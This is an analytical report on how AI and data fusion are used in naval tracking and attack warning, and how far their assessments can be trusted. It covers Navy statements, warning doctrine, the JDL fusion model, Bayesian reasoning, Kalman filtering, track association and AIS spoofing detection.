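# AI in naval intelligence fusion and attack warning, and how far its assessments can be trusted

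## Naval warning and the ideas needed to judge it

Naval intelligence fusion combines reports from several sources (satellite images, radar, radio intercepts and the transponder signals ships broadcast about themselves) into one estimate of what is at sea, where it is and what it is doing. Its basic product is the track, a running estimate of one vessel's or aircraft's identity, position and movement. Analysts use many tracks to judge an adversary's force posture, meaning where its forces are, how ready they are and how they are arranged. Sometimes they also issue a warning, a statement that an attack within a stated time is likely enough to call for a decision. Navies now use AI for parts of this work, and the US Navy wants it to help with the forecasting too.

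### What the Navy wants and what it has shown

Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza commands Naval Information Forces, which prepares the Navy's intelligence, communications and cyber personnel. At the Sea-Air-Space exposition in Maryland on April 20, 2026, he described a "human-machine team" that would "anticipate adversary actions and recommend optimal courses of action" (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*). A maritime operations center is the headquarters from which a fleet commander directs forces and receives intelligence.

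Vernazza was describing a future system. In February he had been more tentative, telling reporters about operational planning that "There's probably some AI to be done there," according to GovCIO Media's *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual*. MeriTalk reported that he envisioned a commander walking onto the watch floor and seeing live sensor data, open-source intelligence and social media fused in a single view. The software would also suggest which weapon to use on which target, though Vernazza insisted that this was not "about replacing the commander".

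Officials describe present use more modestly. On the day of Vernazza's April speech, Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, who directs warfighting integration on the Navy staff, said the centers were already using AI to make sense of large volumes of data, generate courses of action by modeling responses to an adversary's moves, and exchange data automatically between machines. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026) gives no performance figures for these uses. Two months earlier, the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, had said that he was "not satisfied with where we are in the AI journey". *WEST 2026* (2026), an article in FedTech, a magazine from the technology vendor CDW, listed decision support and maritime domain awareness (knowing what is at sea) among the tools the Navy was still piloting. The two accounts are compatible, since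 a tool can be active in one headquarters as a trial.

*NAVIFOR Highlights Information Warfare Capabilities and Readiness at Sea Air Space 2026* (Rodriguez, 2026), the command's own article on the exposition, covers a new master's degree in AI but omits the claim about anticipating adversaries. The omission fits the reading that the claim was an aspiration, but it is weak evidence because a press office chose what to include.

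In July 2026 the Acting Secretary of the Navy, Hung Cao, signed a data and AI strategy built around a five-step "Bits2Effects Cycle". *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) lists the early steps as capturing sensor data automatically instead of discarding it, moving it off ships with poor communications, and automating the security markings that decide who may see it. A forecasting system would need these steps, but they don't produce forecasts. In GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO*, the service's technology chief said the strategy's success will be judged by spending, the time a process takes, and how far the Navy has compressed the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. These measure cost and speed, so a headquarters could improve on all of them while its forecasts got worse. None of these public statements includes a figure for how often a system's forecasts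 of an adversary's actions came true.

### Who receives a warning, and what they can do with it

The maritime operations center grew out of dissatisfaction with the ordinary staff hierarchy, in which each level reviews information, interprets it and passes it up. Joint headquarters instead use a matrix, in which standing departments lend people to teams that each produce one thing the commander needs. The U.S. Navy's *Maritime Operations at the Operational Level of War* (2008) presents the center as a version of that matrix for use at sea. There are ten fleet centers today, and the Navy aims to certify every fleet headquarters' center by 2027, according to Smith's *MOC Intelligence Professionals Enable Decision Advantage for the High-End Fight* (2025). Smith, a Navy intelligence officer who stood watch in the Fifth Fleet's center in Bahrain, treats predicting enemy movement and evaluating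 intent as ordinary parts of the intelligence staff's job, with or without AI.

The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) describes two layers inside the center. Permanent teams, often with watch floors staffed around the clock, handle intelligence, logistics, communications and fires (the use of weapons). Boards and working groups draw members from across the staff to settle questions such as where to point the sensors or what the rules of engagement allow. Three cells divide planning by time frame. Current operations deals with "what is", future operations with "what if", and future plans with "what's next".

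A warning of an imminent event would normally reach the commander through the current operations cell. That cell maintains the common operating picture, the shared display of where everyone is, and watches for events the commander has asked to hear about at once. When one occurs, the cell reports it and offers options. The commander usually leads a numbered fleet, which is the highest tactical command in Navy doctrine, though CIMSEC's *Bringing Back the Fleet?* points out that some fleet staffs, such as Fifth Fleet's, may also run the maritime part of a joint campaign. The warning can also go up to the regional combatant command and down to strike groups at sea. Smith expects the downward path to matter more in a major war, because ships that have lost their communications cannot fill gaps in their own intelligence and the center would have to do it for them. An error in the center's picture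 would then reach ships that have little means of correcting it.

The commander who accepts a warning can do roughly four things.

- Seek more intelligence, by asking the collection managers to redirect a satellite, aircraft or submarine.
- Raise readiness, so that crews and weapons can respond sooner.
- Move ships, out of reach of an attack or into position to meet one.
- Fire. The fires cell handles both deliberate targeting, which works from a plan, and dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan. Its core is small: the Marine Corps Association's *Fleet Fire Support Officer* counts one lead, two planners and one head of Tomahawk missile planning, with others joining as needed.

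A mistake does far more harm with some of these options than with others. An unnecessary satellite pass means the satellite misses something else. Raising readiness tires crews, and an adversary may notice ships moving and read the movement as a threat. A missile cannot be recalled after launch. The probability needed to justify acting therefore depends on the option, and if a warning system reports only that an alarm threshold has been crossed, the choice of threshold has already settled part of the commander's decision.

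Time also limits the choice. The Naval War College calls time the most critical factor in operations, because nobody can recover it once lost, and lists warning time and reaction time among its elements. A group of ships making 20 knots can cover 480 nautical miles with a day's warning, but only a third of a nautical mile with a minute's.

### Tactical and strategic warning

That contrast resembles an old distinction in American intelligence, which *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) recounts. During the Cold War, strategic warning meant notice before an attack, ideally while the enemy was still preparing it. Tactical warning meant notice that the enemy had begun hostilities, and it could come at any time between launch and impact. A 1979 directive from the Director of Central Intelligence gave strategic warning to the intelligence agencies and left tactical warning to the operational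 forces. The scheme suited a period when the main fear was a massive Soviet nuclear strike.

Some later writers distinguished strategic from tactical warning by time, with strategic warning coming six months to two years ahead and tactical warning days to weeks ahead. Others went by the scale of the threat or the seniority of the person receiving the warning. A judgement that a fleet will attack in ten days is therefore strategic warning in the Cold War sense, since nobody has fired, but tactical warning on the later time scale. A vendor or official who promises "tactical warning" from AI could mean either, and the two are very different capabilities. This report uses the Cold War sense throughout, in which tactical warning means that a missile is in flight and strategic warning means that someone is preparing an attack.

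Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, would replace both words with four functions: exploring the whole range of threats, tracking particular threats as they develop, supporting decisions in a fast-moving crisis, and communicating the warning explicitly to someone with the authority to act. He bases these on the warning literature and consultations with practitioners. The last function follows a point made by Cynthia Grabo, an early and influential writer on warning, who held that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has been warned. By that standard, a probability on a screen that no one reads is not yet a warning. John Bird, a former National Intelligence Officer for Warning, said of timing that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment". Audiences also learn to ignore warning that comes too early or too often.

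Proctor's objection to the old terms is fair for organising an intelligence service, but the Cold War distinction between tactical and strategic warning is still useful for judging AI, because there is much more evidence about tactical warning. In the foreword to the July strategy, which DefenseScoop (2026) quotes, Cao wrote that naval forces had defeated "hundreds of drones, cruise missiles, and ballistic missiles" from Iran and its proxies that year. Each of those engagements began with some form of tactical warning and soon ended in an outcome that the crew could observe. Cao's figure leaves out false alarms and misses, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Strategic warning offers far fewer cases, and their outcomes are harder to interpret. If a fleet commander moves ships after a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been false, or the move may have deterred the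 adversary.

### From signal to impact: the JDL model

Getting from a radar echo to the judgment "they may attack this week" takes several different kinds of inference. These are usually classified using a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defense body whose data fusion group began work in the mid-1980s on a common vocabulary for the field. *Reclassifying Fusion*, a single-author preprint by Passmore, gives a detailed history of the model and sharply criticizes it. The first version had four levels: refinement of objects, of situations, of threats, and of the fusion process itself. In 1998–99, Alan Steinberg, Christopher Bowman and Franklin White revised the model, adding a Level 0 for raw signals and broadening "threat refinement" into "impact assessment".

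| Level | What it estimates or controls | An example at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 0, signal | Whether a measurement contains anything real | A bright patch in a radar image is a hull, not a wave |
| 1, object | One thing's identity, position and movement | The hull is a frigate, heading south at 15 knots |
| 2, situation | Relations among things | The frigate and four other ships are escorting a troop transport |
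| 3, impact | What participants may do, and with what effect | The group may attempt a landing within three days |
| 4, process | Where to look next | An aircraft goes to check the transport |

The 1998–99 revision also recast fusion as one general problem, estimating the state of some entity from uncertain observations, but it separated the lower levels from the higher ones. Levels 0 and 1 deal with properties of individual things, mostly continuous quantities such as position and speed. Levels 2 and 3 deal with relations between things, where the number of possibilities grows very rapidly. Forty tracked ships form 780 pairs, so even the question of which pairs are in communication has 2^780 possible answers. A system's success at tracking ships is therefore poor evidence that it can judge a fleet's intentions well.

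In 2002 Erik Blasch and Susan Plano proposed a Level 5 for the human user, arguing that the earlier model had left the user out. It covers matters such as how far the operator trusts the output and where attention goes. Another group later added a Level 6 for managing the mission. A 2004 revision stressed that a system must weigh each source by its reliability, because a precise source that is often wrong can do more harm than a vague one that is usually right. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), a history by the model's architects, is dedicated to Bowman, who died before it was finished.

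The designers meant any level to be able to pass information to any other, but readers naturally take the level numbers for steps in a sequence. Passmore considers this the most damaging confusion in the scheme. In practice, information does move both ways. If a landing is suspected at Level 3, an aircraft is sent to look at the transport, and knowing the formation at Level 2 helps to identify a doubtful ship at Level 1. Steinberg argued in 2022 that the levels sort the kinds of entity being estimated (signals, objects, relations, courses of events) and that Level 4 is control rather than estimation.

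Using expectations to interpret ambiguous contacts is useful but dangerous. If the staff reads a contact as a warship because it expects an attack, and then treats the warship as new evidence of an attack, it has counted its own expectation twice.

The Navy's public claims fall at different levels of this model. "Making sense of data" could mean almost anything from Level 0 to Level 2, while "anticipate adversary actions" is Level 3. Recommending a course of action goes beyond estimation to deciding what to do, so a good recommendation must reflect the commander's priorities as well as an accurate forecast.

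### Bayes' rule in odds form

Level 3 is where probabilities of attack come from, and there is a standard rule for how evidence should change one. Write the probability as odds, so that 1% becomes 1 to 99. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence. They should start from the base rate, which is how often attacks happen in comparable periods. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. For an attack A and evidence E, the rule in symbols is

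P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | not A)].

Suppose the odds of an attack in the coming week are 1 to 99, and the adversary's refueling ships then leave port together, which is ten times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary week. The odds rise to 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

The figure is much lower than many people expect because peaceful weeks are so common. If 100 of 10,000 comparable weeks include an attack, and the refueling ships sail in 60% of those weeks and 6% of the others, they sail in 60 attack weeks and 594 peaceful ones. A sailing is strong evidence of an attack, but most sailings still happen in peaceful weeks. The prior odds matter as much as the evidence. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the same sailing gives a probability of only 1%.

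An analyst who reports only the most likely outcome would see a 9% chance of attack and write "no attack". Proctor criticizes ordinary analysis for this habit and wants warning officers to attend to possibilities over probabilities. Even if he is right about the habit, the probability is still useful. Nine percent in a week is nine times the usual risk, which is enough to justify sending an aircraft to look but far too little to justify firing. Calling an attack "possible" would not distinguish a 1% risk from a 40% risk.

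Three more terms help in judging whether to believe the 9%. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a system is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgement is, as distinct from how probable the event is. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when it was collected and what has happened to it since. A system could be well calibrated over hundreds of past weeks and still base this week's 9% on one refueling ship whose position came from its own transponder and which nobody had seen leave port.

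## Combining sensor reports into ship tracks

The refueling ship in the last example could be located only because it was broadcasting its position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder that sends out a ship's identity, position, speed and course. International rules require one on every passenger ship and on other vessels above 300 gross tons, though warships are exempt. A ship transmits every 2 seconds to 3 minutes, depending on its type and speed, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), a study of false AIS positions worldwide. A merchant ship is therefore easy to track if its crew follows the rules. An adversary's fleet has no reason to broadcast its position, so tracking it takes sensors that work without the ships' cooperation.

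### What each sensor can show

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | Claimed identity, position, speed and course | Whether the claims are true; any ship that isn't transmitting |
| Shipborne and coastal radar | Position and motion of hulls in range, updated constantly | Who they are; anything over the horizon; small boats among waves |
| Radar satellite | Hulls over a wide area, at night and through cloud | Usually the identity; everything between passes |
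| Optical satellite | Shape and length, sometimes the class of ship | Anything at night or under cloud; everything between passes |
| Radio-frequency detection | That a radar or radio is transmitting, roughly where, and often which type | Ships that keep their transmitters off |
| Sonar | Submarines, and engine or propeller noise that may suggest a class | Often the range, if the operator only listens |

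The curve of the Earth limits how far radar can detect ships. The distance to the radio horizon is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in meters. Raymaker and colleagues use this formula to estimate how far a transmitter on shore can interfere with ships, and the same geometry applies to radar. An antenna 30 meters up can detect a hull 10 meters high out to about 36 kilometers, or 19 nautical miles, so it covers only a tiny part of the sea that a fleet headquarters has to watch.

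Satellites cover the rest, but with gaps between images. If a ship capable of 20 knots appears in one image and the next image comes six hours later, the ship could by then be anywhere within 120 nautical miles, a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles that will also contain other ships.

The sensors also differ in how accurately they locate a ship. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a shipboard fusion system on one voyage near Zhoushan, on China's east coast. The researchers put a GPS logger, accurate to 3–5 meters, on a 62-meter ferry and compared its positions with those from the other sensors. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 215 meters for radar and 87 meters for AIS. Much of the AIS error probably comes from out-of-date position reports, since a ship making 10 knots covers 87 meters in 17 seconds. Radar error grows with distance because the beam spreads.

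### Detecting a ship

The first step is to decide whether a measurement contains a ship. Waves, rain and birds also reflect radar, so the software needs a threshold for how strong an echo must be to count as a possible ship. If a satellite image covers 100 million small cells of sea, and waves alone push one cell in a million over the threshold, the image will contain about 100 false ships. A higher threshold removes most of them, but it also removes some fishing boats and anything built to reflect little radar.

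Learned models are most common at this step, particularly for camera images. Liu and colleagues tested YOLO11n, a small general-purpose detector, using average precision, a score that rises when the detector finds more ships and falls when it draws false boxes. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the ship's true outline by at least 50%. The detector scored 58% when trained only on everyday photographs. Further training on ship images raised the score to 91%, and higher-resolution input raised it to 94%. This final version scored 63% when boxes had to fit the ships more closely.

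The increase from 58% to 91% came entirely from the training images. This is a concern for navies because a detector trained on ferries and cargo ships may do much worse on an adversary's warships, since good photographs of them are scarcer. The 94% comes from visible-light video of civilian traffic on one voyage, so it is little evidence of how well the system would work at night, in heavy weather or against deliberate concealment.

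The US Navy is now putting this kind of model on warships. In October 2026 it awarded Applied Intuition, a company that also makes software for driverless cars, a production contract covering five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) describes a system that uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels, and alerts the bridge to any on a dangerous course. The system also creates machine-readable records of surface contacts, which should reduce the Navy's dependence on hand-copied paper logs. Those records may matter more for warning than the alerts do, because analysts need a record of usual movements to recognize an unusual one.

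Public accounts of the program contain no accuracy figures. The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* cites a reported price of $25 million and notes that the Navy has not named the ships. Accounts of the earlier prototype differ. In March, Applied Intuition (2026) announced that the prototype performed "real-time automated detection, classification, and recording", but according to the October coverage, the company said it collected training data and ran no production AI. Both could be true if the March models were experimental. In either case, the prototype provides little evidence of how well the new system will work.

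NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) has built a deep-learning system that detects and tracks vessels from the sounds they make underwater. The system had its first operational tests at sea in September 2025, according to CMRE's *Data Knowledge and Operational Effectiveness* (2026), which doesn't give the results.

### Estimating position and speed

Two sensors rarely put a ship at exactly the same point. Suppose one estimate of its north–south position has a standard deviation of 2 nautical miles, meaning that about two-thirds of such estimates fall within 2 miles of the truth. Another has a standard deviation of 4. If their errors are independent, the best average weights each estimate by one over its variance (the standard deviation squared):

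weight of the first = (1/2²) / (1/2² + 1/4²) = 0.8, leaving 0.2 for the second

combined standard deviation = 1 / √(1/2² + 1/4²) ≈ 1.8 nautical miles.

If the first sensor puts the ship 10 miles north of a reference point and the second puts it 15 miles north, the combined estimate is 11 miles. The second sensor improves the precision only from 2 miles to 1.8, and even that gain disappears if the two reports share a hidden source.

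The combined standard deviation doesn't depend on the reported positions, so two reports 30 miles apart would produce the same low figure of 1.8. The combined position would then fall where neither sensor had detected a ship. The formula is valid only if both reports concern the same ship, which has to be checked separately.

Bad weights can also make fusion worse than using one sensor. On the Zhoushan ferry, Liu and colleagues found that averaging AIS and radar with fixed weights gave an error of about 100 meters, compared with 87 for AIS alone. Their own method, which reduces radar's weight as distance grows, lowered the error to 70. But with the constants they publish, radar would get at most about one part in 8,000 of the weight, even at the closest range, although they describe radar as counting for more when ships are close. It is hard to see how such a small contribution could explain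 the improvement.

Ships move between reports, so a tracker must also predict their positions. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and update. The prediction step moves the ship's estimated position forward at its last estimated speed and widens the uncertainty. The update step averages the prediction with the new report, using the same kind of weights as above.

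Take a ship last observed heading north at 15 knots. Its position then had a standard deviation of 1 mile and its speed a standard deviation of 2 knots, with independent errors. Two hours pass without a report. The prediction is 30 miles further north. The speed error has had two hours to build up and contributes 4 miles of uncertainty, so the standard deviation is now √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 miles. Then a report with a standard deviation of 2 miles puts the ship 35 miles north. The weight on the new report, called the gain, is

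K = 4.1² / (4.1² + 2²) ≈ 0.81,

and the new estimate is

30 + 0.81 × (35 − 30) ≈ 34 miles,

with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The filter corrects the speed as well. The ship went further than expected, so it was probably going faster than 15 knots, and the same calculation raises the speed estimate to about 17.

This simple version assumes that the ship holds its course and speed between reports. Practical filters add extra uncertainty, called process noise, to allow for turns. If they add too little, the filter follows its own prediction and lags behind a ship that has turned. Raymaker and colleagues track merchant ships with a constant-speed filter, which suits heavy ships that change speed slowly. They restart the filter whenever a ship's reports are more than seven minutes apart. A warship trying to evade surveillance would deliberately violate the assumption by changing course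 or speed.

### Deciding which report belongs to which ship

Association is the matching of new reports to existing tracks, or of one sensor's contacts to another's. A tracker usually begins by discarding implausible matches. It measures the difference between a report and a track in standard deviations, and refuses any pair beyond a limit called the gate. Liu and colleagues compare latitude, longitude, speed and course:

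D = √[(Δlat/σ_lat)² + (Δlon/σ_lon)² + (Δspeed/σ_speed)² + (Δcourse/σ_course)²].

The standard deviations were set at 0.005 degrees for latitude and longitude, 3 knots for speed and 3 degrees for course, and the gate, the largest distance D allowed for a possible match, was set at 3. An AIS report and a radar contact with the same speed and course can therefore be up to 0.9 nautical miles apart, north to south, and still be a possible match. An assignment algorithm then picks, from the pairs that pass, the set of one-to-one matches with the smallest total distance.

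There may be only one candidate within 0.9 miles in open water, but six in a strait. Suppose a destroyer and a tanker pass so close together that radar shows a single echo for several minutes, then two echoes moving apart. Based on position and speed, the northern echo has a 55% chance of being the tanker and a 45% chance of being the destroyer. A tracker that has to choose at once will pick the tanker. If that is wrong, the two tracks will have swapped names, and every later report will be assigned to the wrong ship.

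Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps both possibilities. Suppose that an hour later the northern ship switches on a radar, and the signal is ten times as likely to come from the destroyer as from the tanker. The odds that the northern ship is the destroyer rise from 45:55 to 450:55, or about 89%. The tracker can then correct the whole track history, which it could not do if it had chosen one possibility at the crossing and discarded the other.

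The difficulty is the number of hypotheses. Ten ships and ten new contacts allow 3,628,800 complete pairings, and each new scan multiplies the total. Practical trackers drop unlikely hypotheses as they go, and may drop the right one. Joint probabilistic data association needs less computation. It updates each track with an average of the nearby contacts, weighted by how probable each match is, so it doesn't have to keep a long list of hypotheses. However, the tracks of two ships sailing close together can drift into one another. NATO CMRE is working on factor graphs, which link each measurement to the unknown quantities it helps estimate. Solving the graph as a whole allows trackers to revise earlier positions and matches when a late report arrives.

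Liu and colleagues used 135 minutes of recordings from the Zhoushan voyage to compare several methods for matching AIS to radar. In the table, precision is the share of a method's matches that were right, and recall is the share of the true matches it found.

| Method | Precision, open water | Precision, narrow channel | Precision, port | Recall, all waters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' gate and assignment | 84.6% | 83.6% | 82.0% | 79.9% |
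| Joint probabilistic data association | 67.9% | 53.7% | 50.9% | 84.4% |
| Multiple hypothesis tracking | 54.9% | 33.1% | 31.9% | 72.5% |

This is awkward for the argument I have just given in favor of several hypotheses, since the method that keeps them finished last.

The scoring partly explains this result. The test sampled matches every second, but a tracker that keeps several hypotheses benefits only once later evidence settles which is right. Liu and colleagues also observed that both older methods often linked one ship to several contacts. The result also depends on how carefully the team tuned the rival methods, and they list settings only for their own. The test is good evidence that keeping several hypotheses doesn't guarantee better matches, but only weak evidence against the approach.

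Even the best result deserves some caution. Human annotators decided which matches were true by comparing positions and movements, as the algorithm does, so both could be wrong about the same pairs. The radar was in manual plotting mode, in which an operator chooses the echoes, so the test provides little evidence about automatic detection. The paper also gives two precision figures for the same method in open water, 84.6% and 83.2%, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

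Overall precision was 83%. If a judgement about a formation depends on five such matches, each with an independent 83% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 40%. Repeated observation should improve those odds, though errors in crowded water tend to occur together.

Crowding had a stronger effect on matching camera images to tracks. Accuracy was 97% in open water, 75% in the narrow channel and 80% in port. Matching by bearing alone, without an estimate of distance, was 32% accurate overall, because ships at different distances can have the same bearing. The team used different settings for each type of water, so a ship moving from one type to another would have to switch settings correctly.

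### Identifying the ship

A good position does not establish who the ship is. Identity evidence combines through Bayes' rule in the odds form given earlier. Suppose a contact has a 20% prior probability of being a particular warship, perhaps because it is one of five similar ships that could have reached the area. The odds are 1 to 4. A radar signal from the contact is six times as likely if it is that warship as if it is one of the others, and its length in a satellite image is three times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent,

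(1/4) × 6 × 3 = 4.5,

which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%.

If the analyst already knew about the radar signal when measuring a blurred image, using the length may count the same evidence twice, in which case the probability is 60%. The ratio of 6 also depends on the adversary not having fitted the same radar to a decoy. If it has, the signal no longer distinguishes the decoy from the real ship.

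Image classifiers can supply part of this evidence, but a score of 82% does not necessarily mean an 82% chance that the label is correct. The score depends on how common each class of ship was in the training images, and a class that made up half of those images may be very rare in the waters where the navy uses the classifier.

Learned models can also help match a track that ends when a ship's transponder goes silent to one that appears later. They use past voyages to estimate where a ship of that type, on that course, would probably reappear, then rank the later tracks as possible matches. Liu and colleagues tested a much easier version of the problem, in which they removed the transponder (AIS) data from recordings while radar kept following the ship. Switching straight to radar made the track jump 210 meters. Blending in a prediction from the earlier fused track, with a weight that faded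 over time, cut the jump to 23 meters. This is useful for steady navigation, but it doesn't show that a model can find the same ship again after six hours with no sensor tracking it.

NATO CMRE is using learned models to analyse ship movements near undersea cables and pipelines. One tool classifies trajectories to separate suspicious patterns from normal traffic and reduce false alarms. The centre reports an improvement in this tool but does not say how large it was. Researchers there are also trying to tell from sparse AIS reports whether a ship is dragging its anchor.

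### False positions, silent ships and swapped identities

An AIS position can be false because the ship's GPS receiver has been spoofed or because the crew is deliberately broadcasting a false position. In GPS spoofing, a transmitter sends counterfeit satellite signals, which cause the ship's receiver to compute a wrong position. The ship's transponder then broadcasts that position without any action by the crew. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) cites incidents in 2023–2024 in which spoofing made more than 100 ships in the Eastern Mediterranean appear at airports at the same time.

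Raymaker and colleagues designed a method to detect both obviously false positions, such as a ship at an airport, and false tracks across open sea, which are harder to identify. The method flags any position that is on land, implies a speed above 60 knots, or lies more than 5 kilometers from the Kalman filter's prediction. An episode begins when the method flags at least 70% of a ship's positions over 30 minutes. It then looks for several ships with the same problem in the same area at the same time, which points to an outside transmitter.

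The team applied it to more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025 and found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 of them. The episodes clustered in 31 zones. Independent reports support a spoofing explanation in 13 zones, nine more have a distinctive pattern but no outside confirmation, and the team considers the other nine only suggestive. In the Red Sea, false tracks from January 2025 followed the same latitude as the false track of the container ship MSC Antonia before it ran aground that May. The latitudes matched to five decimal places, or about a meter, so a coincidence is very unlikely.

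Some of the unconfirmed zones are less convincing. In the Gulf of Mexico, the strict test flagged 13 ships and the loose one flagged 1,196. Those jumps happened on December 31, as did a spike near the Canary Islands, and a similar event at the Panama Canal happened on January 31. Month-end dates would also fit a data-handling fault, although the Gulf pattern also appears in a separate US government feed. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which searches AIS for similar patterns, flagged events near Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may also be data errors. It concludes that AIS alone cannot establish the cause.

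The method misses position shifts under 5 kilometers and episodes shorter than half an hour. It also sets aside any ship that is alone in reporting odd positions, on the assumption that the ship is either falsifying them or has a faulty transmitter. For naval intelligence, a single ship falsifying its position may be the most interesting case. The sanctioned tanker Hyperion, for example, broadcast false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing odd. Raymaker and colleagues point out that a tanker would do this instead of switching off its transmitter because insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign.

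Radar is the obvious way to check AIS positions within its range. If a false AIS position is several miles from the real ship, the gate will reject the match, and the display will show a named ship with no radar echo and, several miles away, an unidentified echo. An operator who notices both has good reason to suspect deception. But a shift of half a mile would pass the gate, and a system that gives AIS nearly all the weight would then move the fused position by almost the full half mile.

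A satellite radar contact without an AIS signal could be a warship, a boat too small to need a transponder, or a merchant ship whose messages the receivers missed. When a tracked ship's AIS signal disappears, the tracker can only extrapolate the old track, with growing uncertainty, until another sensor picks the ship up. Radio-frequency detection helps if the crew has turned off AIS but left the navigation radar on.

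Ships can also be misidentified when two of them use the same AIS identity number. If they are 100 miles apart and report ten minutes apart, the combined track implies a speed of 600 knots, which the speed test catches. Raymaker and colleagues also look for a number whose name, callsign or flag has changed. Neither check catches a ship that copies all the details and starts transmitting close to where the original has just gone silent.

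A swapped identity is hard to notice because each new radar report improves the position estimate, so the track looks more reliable on the display even though it has the wrong name. A track therefore needs a separate probability for its identity, along with the time of the last observation that could distinguish the ship from others.

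## Judging force posture and intent from tracks and reports

An analyst can learn something from five ships moving together even if the identities of one or two are uncertain. This kind of judgment belongs to Level 2 of the JDL model, which moves from identifying each ship to working out how the ships are related.

### From tracks to formations

Good tracks alone don't reveal a force's posture or intent. In a 2006 NATO keynote, *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, Alan Steinberg, who helped revise the JDL model, observed that knowing x is healthy, wealthy and wise doesn't reveal whether x is married to y. Similarly, perfect tracks of a frigate and a tanker don't establish that the tanker is there to refuel the frigate. Sensors can't observe most such relationships, so someone has to infer them from what the ships do.

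Software can start by looking for ships that keep the same speed and course for hours. In a shipping lane, this is weak evidence that the ships belong together, because unrelated merchant ships do the same. A shared turn is stronger evidence. Suppose ships in formation turn within five minutes of each other 90% of the time, and unrelated ships in the lane do so 3% of the time. One shared turn then multiplies the odds that two ships belong together by 30, unless it happens at a bend in the lane, where all ships turn. *Information Fusion for Situational Awareness* (Salerno, Hinman and colleagues, 2003), a US Air Force paper, reported that researchers had already used Bayesian methods to group forces into military units.

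The analyst then compares the group with the order of battle, which is the staff's list of an adversary's units, their usual ships and their home ports. If a known landing group has three landing ships, two escorts and a tanker, and the sensors have found everything except the tanker, the analyst will expect a tanker nearby. Steinberg describes the same pattern on land, where finding a fire-control radar leads to a search for the missile launchers it serves.

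This is a good way to direct a search, but an expected ship must not appear on the display as a found one. If the adversary left the tanker in port, the group has much less range than the display implies. Steinberg's notation helps here, because each statement carries its own probability:

(relation, entities, place, time, probability).

Writing an assessment as "The tanker is supporting the frigate, here, at noon, confidence 0.6" keeps the uncertainty with the claim, which is lost when a map shows only a line between the two ships.

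### What an anomaly score measures

Another approach is to learn what ships normally do and flag departures. A model trained on years of tracks estimates how common each speed, route and port visit is for a given type of ship, place and season. One common form of anomaly score is

score = −log₁₀ P(x | normal traffic),

where x is the observed behavior. Behavior with a probability of one in 1,000 scores 3, and one in a million scores 6.

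The formula contains no term for hostility. To treat x as evidence of an attack, an analyst needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing x if an attack is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. The score gives only the second probability. A cargo ship drifting in mid-ocean with a broken engine might score 5, though engines are no more likely to fail before an attack. A fleet that prepares for war by repeating its usual spring activity will score close to zero.

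The estimate of what is normal can be wrong too. Suppose the number of warships at sea from one base averages 6, with a standard deviation of 2. Under a bell curve, 12 or more would be at sea about one day in 740. But if the fleet holds a four-day exercise every year with at least that many ships, it happens about one day in 91, so the model makes a routine event look eight times rarer than it is. Adding the season to the model fixes this, but if an adversary exercises every spring, the detector will then ignore a spring sailing even when it isn't an exercise.

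A detector can also produce far more false alerts than true ones. One that monitors 2,000 ships and flags the most unusual 1% each day will produce 7,300 alerts a year. If ten of that year's ship-days (one ship on one day) involve real preparation for an attack, and the detector flags six of them, fewer than one alert in 1,000 is correct.

Training a model directly on the run-up to attacks would be better, but there are too few attacks to learn from. Salerno and colleagues considered this the biggest concern in learning patterns for situation awareness. With so few positive cases, the task becomes anomaly detection, and careless handling produces models with many false positives and false negatives. Their paper is more than twenty years old, but faster computers don't solve the problem, because it comes from how rarely fleets attack. They also warned that most learning methods assume independent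 examples. That assumption fails for thirty ships in one exercise, which are closer to one example than to thirty.

The same paper mentions a prototype neural network that labelled an enemy's activity as attack, retreat, feint or hold. It had no "exercise" label, so it would have to classify an exercise as one of those four.

### Capability, opportunity and intent

Steinberg follows Little and Rogova in defining a threat as the product of an agent's capability, opportunity and intent to do harm. Capability covers the weapons, the skills to use them and the means of getting them to the target. Opportunity covers access to the target, its weak points, and the attacker's estimate of the consequences, including retaliation. Intent covers the attacker's goal, the choice of force over trade or coercion, and the desired effect.

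One way to put this into probabilities is

P(threat) = P(capability) × P(opportunity | capability) × P(intent | capability and opportunity).

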